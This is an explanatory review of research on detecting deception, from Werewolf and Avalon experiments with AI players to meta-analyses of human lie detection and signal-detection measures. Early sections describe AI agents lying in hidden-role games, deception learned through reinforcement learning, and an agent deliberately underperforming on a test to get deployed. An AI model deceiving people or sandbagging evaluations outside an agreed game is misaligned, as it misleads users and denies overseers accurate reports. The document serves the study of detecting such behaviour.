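# How well people detect deceptive AI agents in groups of humans and machines

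## What it means to detect a deceiver, and how it is scored

Deception detection is the branch of psychology that studies how well people can tell when someone is misleading them. Most of its experiments present a person with true and false statements made by other people and count how many the person judges correctly. With language models, the programs behind chatbots, the deceiver can now also be an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can talk, vote and bargain along the way. Such agents now join people in games, in online conversation and at work. A mixed group is one that includes both people and AI agents, and this report is about how well the people in it notice an agent that deceives them.

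In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), six people and one AI agent play Werewolf by text chat, without seeing or hearing each other. Two of the seven players are secretly werewolves, and the other five have to work out who they are from what everyone writes and how everyone votes. Roles are assigned at random, so the agent may be on either side.

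Someone reading a message from player 4 can ask whether player 4 is a machine, whether the message is false, and whether player 4 is a werewolf. The first question is identity detection, which the players in this experiment did not have to attempt because they knew which of them was the AI. Knowing this did not help them answer the other two questions. Xu and colleagues print several messages that their agent considered sending as a werewolf. In one, it falsely claims to be the Seer, a villager who may check one player each night, and to have caught player 1. In another, it says only that it would like to watch the discussion for now. Nothing in that message is false, although the agent privately reasoned that its silence would make the others suspect each other. Correctly marking that message "true" would not help a judge identify the werewolf.

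When villagers accuse innocent people in good faith, their statements are false but not deceptive. A Seer who poses as an ordinary villager to stay alive deceives all the other players, even though the Seer is on the honest team.

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, set up the opposite case in a related game, Avalon. Their participants did not know that any AI was playing, and the AI agents were always on the honest side. A participant who identified the AI agents would not have detected a deceiver, because both traitors were human.

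### Deception by people and by machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definitions. To lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. A lie doesn't have to be believed, whereas deception has to succeed but doesn't require a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been sick for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

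Requiring deception to succeed is awkward for research on detection, because a deceiver whom everyone saw through would no longer count as one. A more useful definition of deception is speaking or acting in order to make someone believe something one thinks is false. This includes failed attempts but excludes honest mistakes.

The psychologist Aldert Vrij, whom the encyclopedia quotes, counts unsuccessful attempts too, but only those made "without forewarning". Taken strictly, that condition would mean there are no lies in Werewolf, because everyone has agreed to a game in which some players lie, and Xu and colleagues also warned participants in the consent form that the AI might be dishonest. But players aren't warned who will lie or when, so there is still something to detect. They are probably more on their guard than a person talking to a colleague or a customer service bot.

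The words "intend" and "believe" are hard to apply to AI agents. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define deception without intention. They call a signal deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action does or could benefit the sender. This definition excludes hallucination, the usual term for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material. For example, an agent that gets wrong who died last night, and gains nothing by it, has made an error rather than deceived anyone.

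The definition still refers to the sender's "belief". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a behavioural test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent believes something if it acts differently when the thing is true than when it is false. One could test the Werewolf agent by switching its role. Suppose it votes to protect the werewolves when it is one and to expose them when it is not, but writes "I am a villager" both times. Then it is deceiving in the first case, and we can conclude this without settling whether it has a mind.

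AI agents come to deceive in different ways. Some do it because a researcher told them to in the prompt, the written instructions a model receives. Xu and colleagues, for instance, told some of their agent's training partners to pretend to be villagers. Other agents learn to deceive through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it earns. The main agent in the same study earned 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat, with small penalties for setbacks such as the Seer identifying a werewolf. Such rewards can teach an agent to lie without any instruction to do so, because a werewolf that admits its role loses. An agent can also deceive unprompted when misleading someone serves its goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of an agent that deliberately does badly on a test because it has reasoned that a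 poor result makes its deployment more likely.

Nearly all experiments with human judges use agents that someone told or trained to deceive. It is uncertain how far their results apply to spontaneous deception, and some evidence suggests that the two kinds differ. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared them within one language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, by training simple classifiers on its internal activity. A classifier trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, and one trained on instructed deception was at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, so the two overlap considerably. But when the classifier also had to distinguish fabrication from omission, the one trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

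The model's apparent tendency to omit information rather than fabricate it may matter more for human judges. Scenarios that encouraged fabrication drew an average fabrication score of 6 out of 100, while scenarios that encouraged omission drew an omission score of about 50. Another AI did the scoring and sometimes marked harmless brevity as omission, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. Still, a person who checks each statement for falsehood will not catch an omission, and hidden-role games push deceivers towards false claims.

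### The rules of Werewolf and Avalon

In a hidden-role game, a secret minority deceives a majority that is trying to find it. Werewolf and Mafia are the same game with different role names. Mafia has mafiosi instead of werewolves and usually a detective instead of the Seer. The number of players and the special roles vary. Xu and colleagues used seven players: two werewolves who know each other's roles, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers.

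Play alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. If the Doctor picks the same player, nobody dies. In the morning everyone hears the result. The survivors each speak once, in order, then simultaneously vote or abstain. The player with the most votes leaves without revealing their role. The villagers win when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win as soon as they match the other players in number. The villagers can therefore lose a seven-player game after one wrong vote. If the werewolves kill on the first two nights and the village votes out an innocent player in between, two werewolves and two villagers remain, and the werewolves win.

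Avalon is a game of quests in which no one is killed. In the six-player version that Rahimirad and colleagues used, four players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. There are up to five quests, for parties of two, three, four, three and four players. A leader proposes a party, and everyone discusses it and votes on it. If a majority approves, the party members secretly vote for the quest to succeed or fail, and one vote for failure makes it fail. If the majority rejects the party, the next player becomes leader. Good wins after three successful quests. Evil wins after three failed quests or five rejected proposals in a row. This version left out the full game's special roles, the best known of which is Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil and has to hide that knowledge.

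Avalon gives players harder evidence than Werewolf does. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of them Evil. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, is Good. The others can work this out without judging whether anyone sounds dishonest, so finding Evil players this way shows skill at logic more than skill at detecting lies.

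### Chance levels

The chance level is the score that guessing would give, and it depends on the task. When a judge has to label statements as true or false and half of them are lies, chance is 50%, and a judge who answers "true" every time also scores 50%. A villager who accuses one of six other players at random, when two of them are werewolves, is right one time in three. A score of 45% is therefore below chance in the first task and well above chance in the second.

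The accuracy expected from random guessing also changes during a game. In seven-player Werewolf, once the werewolves have killed someone, each surviving villager faces five others, two of them werewolves, so a random accusation is right 40% of the time. A Good player in six-player Avalon starts at 40%. Naming both traitors is much harder. A random guess succeeds one time in 10 in Avalon and one time in 15 at the start of Werewolf.

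Win rates need their own chance baseline. Suppose that every vote in seven-player Werewolf removed a survivor at random and that the Doctor never guessed right. The villagers would have a 2 in 6 chance of removing a werewolf on the first day and, if they succeeded, a 1 in 4 chance of removing the other on the second. There would be no third day, so they would win one game in twelve. Villagers who lose most of their games may therefore still be detecting werewolves much better than chance. Win rates also mix detection with persuasion, since a villager who has identified a werewolf must still persuade the others.

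### Sensitivity and bias

Even when compared with the right chance level, percent correct mixes a judge's ability to tell the cases apart with the judge's readiness to give one of the answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones right. The other says "old" much more freely and gets 98% of the old faces right but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. The second person's average is lower, but their memories are equally good by signal detection theory's measure.

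Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, name lie detection among the theory's uses. Each statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty. Lies give a stronger impression on average, but both kinds vary, so the two ranges overlap. The judge says "lie" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. From these come two measures:

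d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average lie and the average truth, and it is 0 for a judge who cannot tell lies from truths. The second measure, c, is how far the criterion is from the neutral point midway between the two averages. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "lie". Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so anyone comparing studies needs to check the sign.

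Across the earlier experiments on human liars reviewed in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), judges correctly classified an average of 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47% (hits) | 53% (misses) |
| Truths | 39% (false alarms) | 61% (correct rejections) |

With equal numbers of lies and truths, accuracy is the average of 47% and 61%, or 54%. For the other measures, z(0.47) is −0.075 and z(0.39) is −0.279, so d′ is −0.075 + 0.279, about 0.20, and c is half of 0.354, about 0.18. The average lie seems more dishonest than the average truth by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the judges lean towards answering "true". This lean hardly affects their accuracy, since judges with the same sensitivity and no lean would get about 54% of both lies and truths right. But it leads them to believe more liars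 and accuse fewer honest people.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions of lies and truths both follow normal curves of equal width, which researchers cannot confirm from yes-or-no answers. Also, z is infinite when a judge catches every lie (a rate of 1) or never accuses an honest speaker (a rate of 0). This happens easily when each person makes only a few judgements, as in a short game. A common remedy is to replace 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of lies or truths the judge saw.

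Some experiments instead present a pair, such as a lie and a truth or a person and a machine, and have the judge say which is which. The judge only has to pick the stronger impression, so no criterion comes into it, and for a judge with no habit of favouring one position the formula is

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The √2 is there because the judge compares two varying impressions, and their difference varies more than either does alone. A d′ of 0.20 would yield about 56% correct on pairs, while 54% correct on pairs corresponds to a d′ of only 0.14. The same percentage therefore reflects less skill on pairs than when judges see one statement at a time. If judges score reliably below 50% on pairs, d′ is negative, which means they can tell the two apart but are taking the fake for the real one.

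## Before 2012: people score near chance, and the signs they look for are weak

Psychologists have run much the same lie-detection experiment for decades. They ask some participants, usually students, to lie or tell the truth about their opinions or an event they have witnessed. Other participants watch, hear or read these statements and judge whether each one is a lie. The judges have never met the speakers, have no training or polygraph, cannot check the statements, and must answer immediately. Usually half of the statements are lies, so chance accuracy is 50%.

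Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* covers 206 documents on such experiments, dated from 1941 to 2005. In all, 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. A typical study had 41 judges and 16 speakers, and each speaker made one statement of about 52 seconds. The averages of 47% correct for lies, 61% for truths and 54% overall come from these studies.

Accuracy in most studies was close to 54%. Average scores ranged from 31% to 73% across the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth answers, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came mostly from small studies, where chance has the largest effect on the average. After removing the variation due to which judges happened to take part, Bond and DePaulo estimated the standard deviation between studies at 4.5 percentage points.

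When judges called a statement a lie, they were right 56% of the time. They called about 57% of statements true, a tendency psychologists call truth bias.

Judges scored 53.9% in studies that gave speakers some reason to succeed and 53.4% in those that did not, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison matters because students with nothing at stake might be poor stand-ins for real liars. Twenty experiments that varied the speakers' motivation directly found that motivated liars were slightly easier to catch. Bond and DePaulo also cited studies of murderers' lies and of lies to lovers, but found no kind of lie that people detected at a rate of much practical use.

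### Why d is not d′

Bond and DePaulo also report an accuracy d of about 0.40 and note that it is larger than most effects social psychologists study. This makes people sound considerably better at detecting lies than 54% does. It is also easy to mistake for the sensitivity measure d′, which averaged only 0.24 in the same literature.

Both d′ and d divide a difference between truths and lies by a standard deviation. For d′, this is the spread of the impressions that individual statements make, while d usually uses the spread of scores among judges. When judges answer only "lie" or "truth", d is the average share of truths they called true minus the average share of lies they called true, divided by the standard deviation of these shares across judges. The difference in the pooled data is about 9 percentage points (61% minus 52%, before rounding), so a d of 0.40 implies a standard deviation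 of about 22 points.

As a result, d depends on how long the test is. Suppose all judges are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. If each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, their shares will have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the 9-point difference gives a d of about 0.5. If each hears 32 of each kind, the standard deviation falls to about 9 points and d rises to about 1.0. d′ is the same in both cases because the judges' ability to spot lies hasn't changed.

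A d′ of 0.24 corresponds to 55% correct at best. Someone who mistook the 0.40 for d′ would expect 58%.

### Seeing, hearing and reading

Judges who watched silent video did hardly better than guessing.

| What the judges had | Correct answers | Statements called true |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

These averages come from different studies, but the 50 studies that compared media directly show the same pattern. In ten such comparisons, judges also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Their accuracy with transcripts was not reliably different from their accuracy with sound, with or without picture. There is less evidence on transcripts than on the other media, but it suggests that most of what a judge can use is in the words. If so, people who talk by text chat, like the Werewolf players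 in the previous section, lose little by not seeing each other's faces.

Bond and DePaulo think judges tend to rely on a stereotype when they watch silent video. People imagine a liar as anxious and ashamed, someone who fidgets and looks away. A speaker who is afraid of not being believed can look like that while telling the truth. In silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to be convincing but only 47% of those who did. Motivation had no effect on how honest the speakers sounded.

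Talking with the speaker doesn't seem to help. In eleven studies that compared a speaker's conversation partner with an onlooker, both were about equally accurate, but the partner was more inclined to believe the speaker. Judges with some earlier exposure to the speaker did slightly better than those without it (56% vs. 52%). Unprepared lies are also slightly easier to detect. A hidden-role game offers some of the conditions that help, since players hear each other repeatedly, but they also talk with the people they have to judge.

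### Professionals and unusually good judges

The 2006 meta-analysis included 2,842 people whose work is supposed to make them good at detecting lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In nineteen studies, professionals and ordinary people judged the same statements. The ordinary people did very slightly better (d = −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055), so any advantage from professional experience in this task is tiny.

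Across all studies, including those without a comparison group, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy and others 53.3%. Most of that gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies. Professionals seemed more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true where others called 56% true, although the direct comparisons found no reliable difference. Detectives in these experiments can't question the speaker or look for evidence, so the results reflect only how well they read people, not detective work as a whole.

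A second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2008), covering 247 samples, examined whether some individuals are better than others at detecting lies. The outcome of a judgement depended more on how credible the speaker seemed than on how skilled the judge was. Some people seem honest and others dishonest, whether or not they are lying. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarises the analysis as showing that judges barely differ in ability.

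Some judges still score high, but chance alone would produce such scores. If 41 judges each assess 16 statements, and each has a true accuracy of 54%, about three will get 12 or more right, a score of at least 75%. A researcher who tested them only once could easily take those three for talented lie detectors. The researcher would have to test them again on new speakers to find out whether they are.

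### What liars do differently

People may score low partly because lying leaves little trace in behaviour. DePaulo and colleagues examined this in *Cues to deception* (2003) by combining 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples. A cue is any feature of behaviour or wording that might distinguish lies from truths, such as voice pitch or the number of details in a story.

Many of the cues had little or no connection with lying. Liars didn't avoid eye contact more than truth-tellers did, for example. The cues that held up mostly concerned the story and the general impression the speaker made. Liars were less forthcoming, and their accounts were less compelling. They also seemed more negative and tense, and their stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as admitted gaps in memory.

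Even the cues that held up were mostly weak. Across 88 behavioural cues, the median difference between liars and truth-tellers is d = 0.10, according to *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Here d is the difference between the average liar and the average truth-teller, in standard deviations of the behaviour. At d = 0.10 the two groups overlap by 96%, and a judge who used one such cue alone, and used it perfectly, would be right 52% of the time. The number of details is among the better cues. Liars give fewer details, and the correlation with lying is −0.20, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. A judge who used this cue perfectly would be right about 58% of the time.

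### Wrong cues or weak cues

A competing explanation for the near-chance scores is that people look for the wrong signs. When researchers surveyed people in 58 countries about how to recognise a liar, averting the gaze was the most common answer in 51. Liars don't reliably avert their gaze, so this false stereotype may mislead judges, and teaching them better cues might improve their accuracy.

But people may not know how they make such judgements. Hartwig and Bond therefore studied which speakers people disbelieve, rather than what people say about their judgements. They collected 128 documents that related judges' verdicts to speakers' behaviour, and compared the correlations with DePaulo and colleagues' data on real lies. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means that speakers show more of the cue when they are lying, or when judges think they are lying.

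| Cue | Correlation with actual lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility of the story | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Uncertain voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Nervous appearance | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| High-pitched voice | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Averted gaze | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Competent appearance | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Gaze influences judges less than they think. Of the 66 cues in the analysis, 30 were more strongly related to their verdicts than averted gaze was. Judges mostly react to whether the speaker seems competent and confident and whether the story makes sense. Relying on competence is a mistake, since seeming incompetent has almost nothing to do with lying. But the cues that make judges suspect a lie do tend to accompany lying. Across 57 cues, the correlation between a cue's link to lying and its link to being judged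 a liar was 0.59. In 25 samples that measured both on the same speakers, the combined correlation was 0.72, although individual samples ranged from −0.68 to 0.97.

Judges give the cues too much weight. On average, a cue was nearly three times as strongly related to their verdicts as to actual lying. Hartwig and Bond found no case in which judges mistook a real sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

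### The lens model

To find out how much each explanation contributes, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. A judge can't observe deception directly and has to infer it from cues, as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. The cues are the lens through which the judge sees the speaker. The model breaks the judge's accuracy down as follows:

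1. Use the cues in a regression equation to predict which speakers are lying. The correlation between these predictions and the truth, R(lying), is a measure of how much the cues reveal.
2. Use the same cues in a second equation to predict which speakers the judges will take for liars. The correlation between these predictions and the actual verdicts, R(verdict), is a measure of how consistently judges respond to the cues.
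3. Correlate the two sets of predictions with each other. This figure, G, is 1 if judges give the cues the same relative weights as the best equation does, and −1 if they read everything backwards.

If whatever the two equations fail to explain is unrelated, accuracy is the product of the three:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(verdict) × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. G should be low if judges use the wrong cues, and R(lying) should be low if there are few good cues.

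From 59 samples, Hartwig and Bond estimated R(lying) at 0.36. From 30 samples they estimated R(verdict) at 0.63. For accuracy they took 0.21, which is the d of about 0.40 from the 2006 meta-analysis converted into a correlation. The equation then requires G to be 0.93:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The smallest number on the right measures how well the cues predict lying. If judges weighted the cues perfectly, G would be 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predict the thing being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, the same judges, using the cues as they do now, would reach an accuracy of about 0.47.

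The weak point of this analysis is G, which Hartwig and Bond did not measure. They obtained it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, so any error in those numbers ends up in G. It also depends on the assumption about the unexplained parts. Judges might pick up on something that no researcher coded, such as an odd turn of phrase, and be right to do so. The full equation has a second term for this:

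accuracy = R(lying) × R(verdict) × G + C × √(1 − R(lying)²) × √(1 − R(verdict)²)

C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. Nobody had reported it for lie detection, so Hartwig and Bond used values of 0.02 to 0.06 from studies of other judgements, which put G between 0.73 and 0.86. These estimates slightly strengthen the wrong-cues explanation, but even with G at 0.73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

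If this is right, giving people a list of valid cues won't make them good lie detectors. Hartwig and Bond recommend trying to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, which an interviewer can attempt by choosing questions well.

### How much more could a judge get out of the cues?

Weak cues can predict lying better when they are combined. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples, covering 26,866 statements, in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues at once. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the truth. Part of that is overfitting, because researchers who know which statements are lies can choose cue weights that happen to fit those statements. Correcting for this lowers the correlation to 0.42, which would give 68% accuracy on new statements.

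The equations' 68% is well above the 54% that people achieve, so statements contain enough information to do better than people do, but it is still far from reliable detection. The equations also have an easier task. A researcher fits them to many statements made in the same situation, already knowing which are lies, whereas a human judge usually meets an unfamiliar speaker in an unfamiliar situation and isn't told which statements are lies. The 68% is also a calculation of how the equations would do on new statements, rather than the result of testing them on any.

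Hartwig and Bond also tested the common objection that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce detectable signs. They compared highly motivated lies, mostly from criminal investigations, with lies told only because an experimenter asked for them. The correlations were almost the same, 0.55 and 0.54. Strong emotion made no reliable difference either. These results seem to conflict slightly with *Cues to deception*, which found that individual cues were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed. Pressure may also affect honest speakers, since innocent suspects want the police to believe them too. However, only 16 of the 144 samples involved highly motivated liars, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

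Adding more cues did not improve the predictions. The best single cue in each study had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying, not far below the 0.52 for all the cues together. The 0.43 overstates how well single cues predict lying, because the best cue in each study was chosen after the fact, but it raises the possibility that people would do better if they attended to fewer cues.

In nine studies, Verschuere and colleagues told some participants to ignore everything except one good cue, usually how detailed the statement was, and let others judge honesty however they liked. In two of the studies, 338 people read alibis. Those who judged honesty freely rated lies and truths nearly the same (d = 0.06), while those who rated only the amount of detail gave truths much higher ratings (d = 1.11), although nobody had told them that the purpose was to detect lies. In a later study, the method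 worked about as well when participants knew the purpose.

These d values again depend on the spread among judges, so they exaggerate how often one person would be right. For the two alibi studies, Verschuere and colleagues also averaged each statement's ratings across participants, chose the best cut-off in one study and applied it to the other. Ratings of detail then classified 65% to 67% of the statements correctly, and free judgements classified 50% to 52%. The 65% to 67% is the accuracy of many readers' pooled ratings, not of a single reader.

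In live interviews, four interviewers questioned 44 people, 21 of whom were lying, and rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10. They judged an account true if it scored 6 or more. This rule was correct for 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. But the study was small and had no comparison group of interviewers who judged without the rule, so we can't tell how much of the 79% was due to it.

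In the last two studies, participants rated either detail alone or several cues including detail. Using detail alone, they were right 59% of the time in the first of these studies and 66% in the second, compared with 54% and 59% using several cues. These are the fairest figures for what one person gains from the method, a difference of 5 to 7 percentage points. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk report Bayes factors of 2.45 for the first study, which is weak evidence of a difference, and 7.95 for the second, which is moderate. A Bayes factor here measures how much more likely the data are if the difference is real than if there is none.

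The single-cue results don't necessarily conflict with the lens model. Judges in ordinary experiments already treat a lack of detail as suspicious, but they combine it inconsistently with other impressions. This inconsistency lowers R(verdict) in the lens model, and a simple rule removes much of the inconsistency. The rule works only if the cue separates lies from truths. When Verschuere and colleagues had people rate averted gaze instead of detail, the difference between lies and truths fell from d = 1.73 to 0.21. A liar who knew the rule could also add details, and none of the comparisons between single-cue and free judgement tested this.

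The promising cues may also be weaker than published studies suggest. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. Suppose the real difference between liars and truth-tellers on some cue is d = 0.10, and an experiment compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The result will be statistically significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be more than six times as large as the real difference.

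Hartwig and Bond's correlations for actual lying fit this pattern. The largest, 0.45, is for seeming indifferent, and it is based on just 100 speakers. The correlation is −0.04 for response length, examined in 49 samples, and zero for smiling, examined in 27. However, Hartwig and Bond found that lies were no easier to predict in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that publication bias didn't inflate their 68% much. Luke's argument most weakens the evidence for individual cues that are supported by only a few impressive results. If it is correct, the weak-cues explanation is stronger than it looked in 2011.

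### Machines that judge human statements

A computer can weigh thousands of features of a text without getting tired or being distracted by a nervous face. In automated verbal deception detection, researchers collect statements labelled as true or false, convert the words into numbers and train a program to tell the two kinds apart. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of this work. It covers 289 reports describing 6,136 classification models, and combines the results of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets.

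The programs had an estimated average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) on data in which half of the statements are lies. They made poor use of the imbalance when one kind of statement was much more common than the other. When 90% of statements were of one kind, the programs were right about 84% of the time, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90%.

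The 74% for machines and the 54% for people come from different material, so they are not evidence that machines are 20 points better. More than 40% of the reports on machines used fake reviews, such as invented reviews of hotels, and one family of review datasets appears in about a quarter of all the reports. In that family, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so a program can learn to tell the two sources apart without learning anything about lying.

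The labels are also a problem, because only 36 of the 289 reports (12%) used statements that researchers could check against known facts, such as a description of a video the speaker had just watched. In another 38%, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. About a quarter inferred the labels from other sources, sometimes the opinions of human raters, who are themselves poor at detecting lies. Accuracy was nearly 6 points higher when researchers trusted participants to comply than when they could verify the statements.

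Loconte and colleagues also estimated accuracy by data source, holding other features of the studies constant. The estimate for in-person experiments, which most resemble those that produced the 54%, was 62%, but it is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 45% to 76%. The estimate for online experiments was 80.5%, perhaps because they yield larger sets of training examples.

Programs also do worse on unfamiliar material. Only 24% of the models were tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, and in those tests accuracy was about 5 points lower. In some earlier studies, a program that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. This limits how useful programs are in a group where people might lie about anything.

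More advanced methods have brought surprisingly little improvement. Language models trained further on examples of lies and truths were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted for a verdict, were 1.2 points less accurate. The second comparison is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, because it rests on 12 reports and Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025.

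Loconte and colleagues argue for an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75% because quite different methods reach similar results. Trained people who score transcripts by hand for features such as detail and coherence reach about 70%, and interviews that make lying mentally harder reach about 71%. This similarity could reflect how much people's words reveal about whether they are lying. It could also reflect the many shortcomings the methods share, such as narrow tasks and uncertain labels. Loconte and colleagues say only that current research conventions are unlikely to raise the ceiling. They propose building a large multilingual collection of statements, including omissions and half-truths as well as fabrications, for training and comparing programs.

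Pairing people with such a program does not always combine the strengths of both. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an otherwise accurate program less accurate, and others in which people relied too much on the program's advice. Their review excluded lies told by language models, so the 74% figure applies only to programs judging what people said or wrote.

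## 1999 to 2025: the habit of believing, and how lies come to light

In 1990 Steven McCornack and Timothy Levine tried to counteract truth bias by warning people that they might hear lies. The warning made people less inclined to believe what they heard, but they still tended to judge it true. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, recalls understanding this result only about a decade later, when Hee Sun Park came up with the idea of the veracity effect. The effect is that people judge truths more accurately than lies, because they tend to believe both. Levine, Park and McCornack described it in a 1999 paper.

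Bond and DePaulo's averages show the habit of believing, with people correctly judging 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Suspicious judges catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, so their overall accuracy stays roughly the same. In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity (d′).

A trusting disposition seems to work the same way. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites large replication studies in which trusting people called more statements true but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

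### Accuracy depends on how many statements are lies

The gains and losses cancel out only when lies and truths are equally common. In 2001 Park and Levine published a formula for any mixture:

accuracy = base rate × lie accuracy + (1 − base rate) × truth accuracy

The base rate is the share of statements that are lies. Lie accuracy is the share of lies that judges classify correctly, and truth accuracy is the share of truths they classify correctly. If lie accuracy is 47%, truth accuracy is 61% and the base rate is 5%, overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.61, or about 60%.

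| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy of the average judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 95% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% |

When lies are rare, the average judge does far worse than someone who believes everyone. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, the judge correctly identifies about 24 of them but also calls about 370 of the 950 truths (39%) lies. Only 6% of those 394 accusations are correct. Since 5% of all the statements are lies, a statement the judge calls a lie is barely more likely to be one than a statement picked at random.

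The formula is arithmetic, so it has predictive value only if the two accuracies stay about the same when the share of lies changes. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, that varied this share. Accuracy rose linearly with the proportion of honest statements, with an average correlation of 0.61. This held whether people talked with the speaker or only watched, and whether they were acquaintances or strangers. Serota (2011) also found support for the model with advertising claims, although how far people believed a claim depended on whether it carried a brand name and whether they could check it before buying.

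*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of Levine's later theory and examines the implications of the usual 50–50 split between lies and truths. By the formula, accuracy falls in a straight line from 61% when nobody lies to 47% when everybody does, and the well-known 54% is the midpoint. Experimenters chose the even split for convenience, and most conversations probably contain far fewer lies.

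People also differ greatly in how often they lie. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, note that a very small minority tell about half of all lies, and Serota, Levine and others have since found similarly lopsided distributions in seven studies from five continents. Suppose 100 people make 100 statements each, 5% of the statements are lies, and five people tell half of the lies. The base rate of lying is then 50% for those five and averages under 3% for the other 95, so knowing who is talking can help more in detecting lies than any cue in what they say.

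### Truth-default theory

Levine built these findings into truth-default theory, which he published in 2014 and explained at length in the 2020 book *Duped*. The theory holds that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true. This is a stronger claim than truth bias. A judge in an experiment may be biased toward answering "true", but the experimenter's question has already prompted the judge to consider that the statement might be a lie. Levine argues that people in ordinary conversation often don't consider this possibility at all, and that they catch almost none of the lies they hear.

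Levine's favourite example comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". The example is good but informal, and measuring the effect is difficult because asking participants whether they believed the assistant gives them a reason to doubt the assistant.

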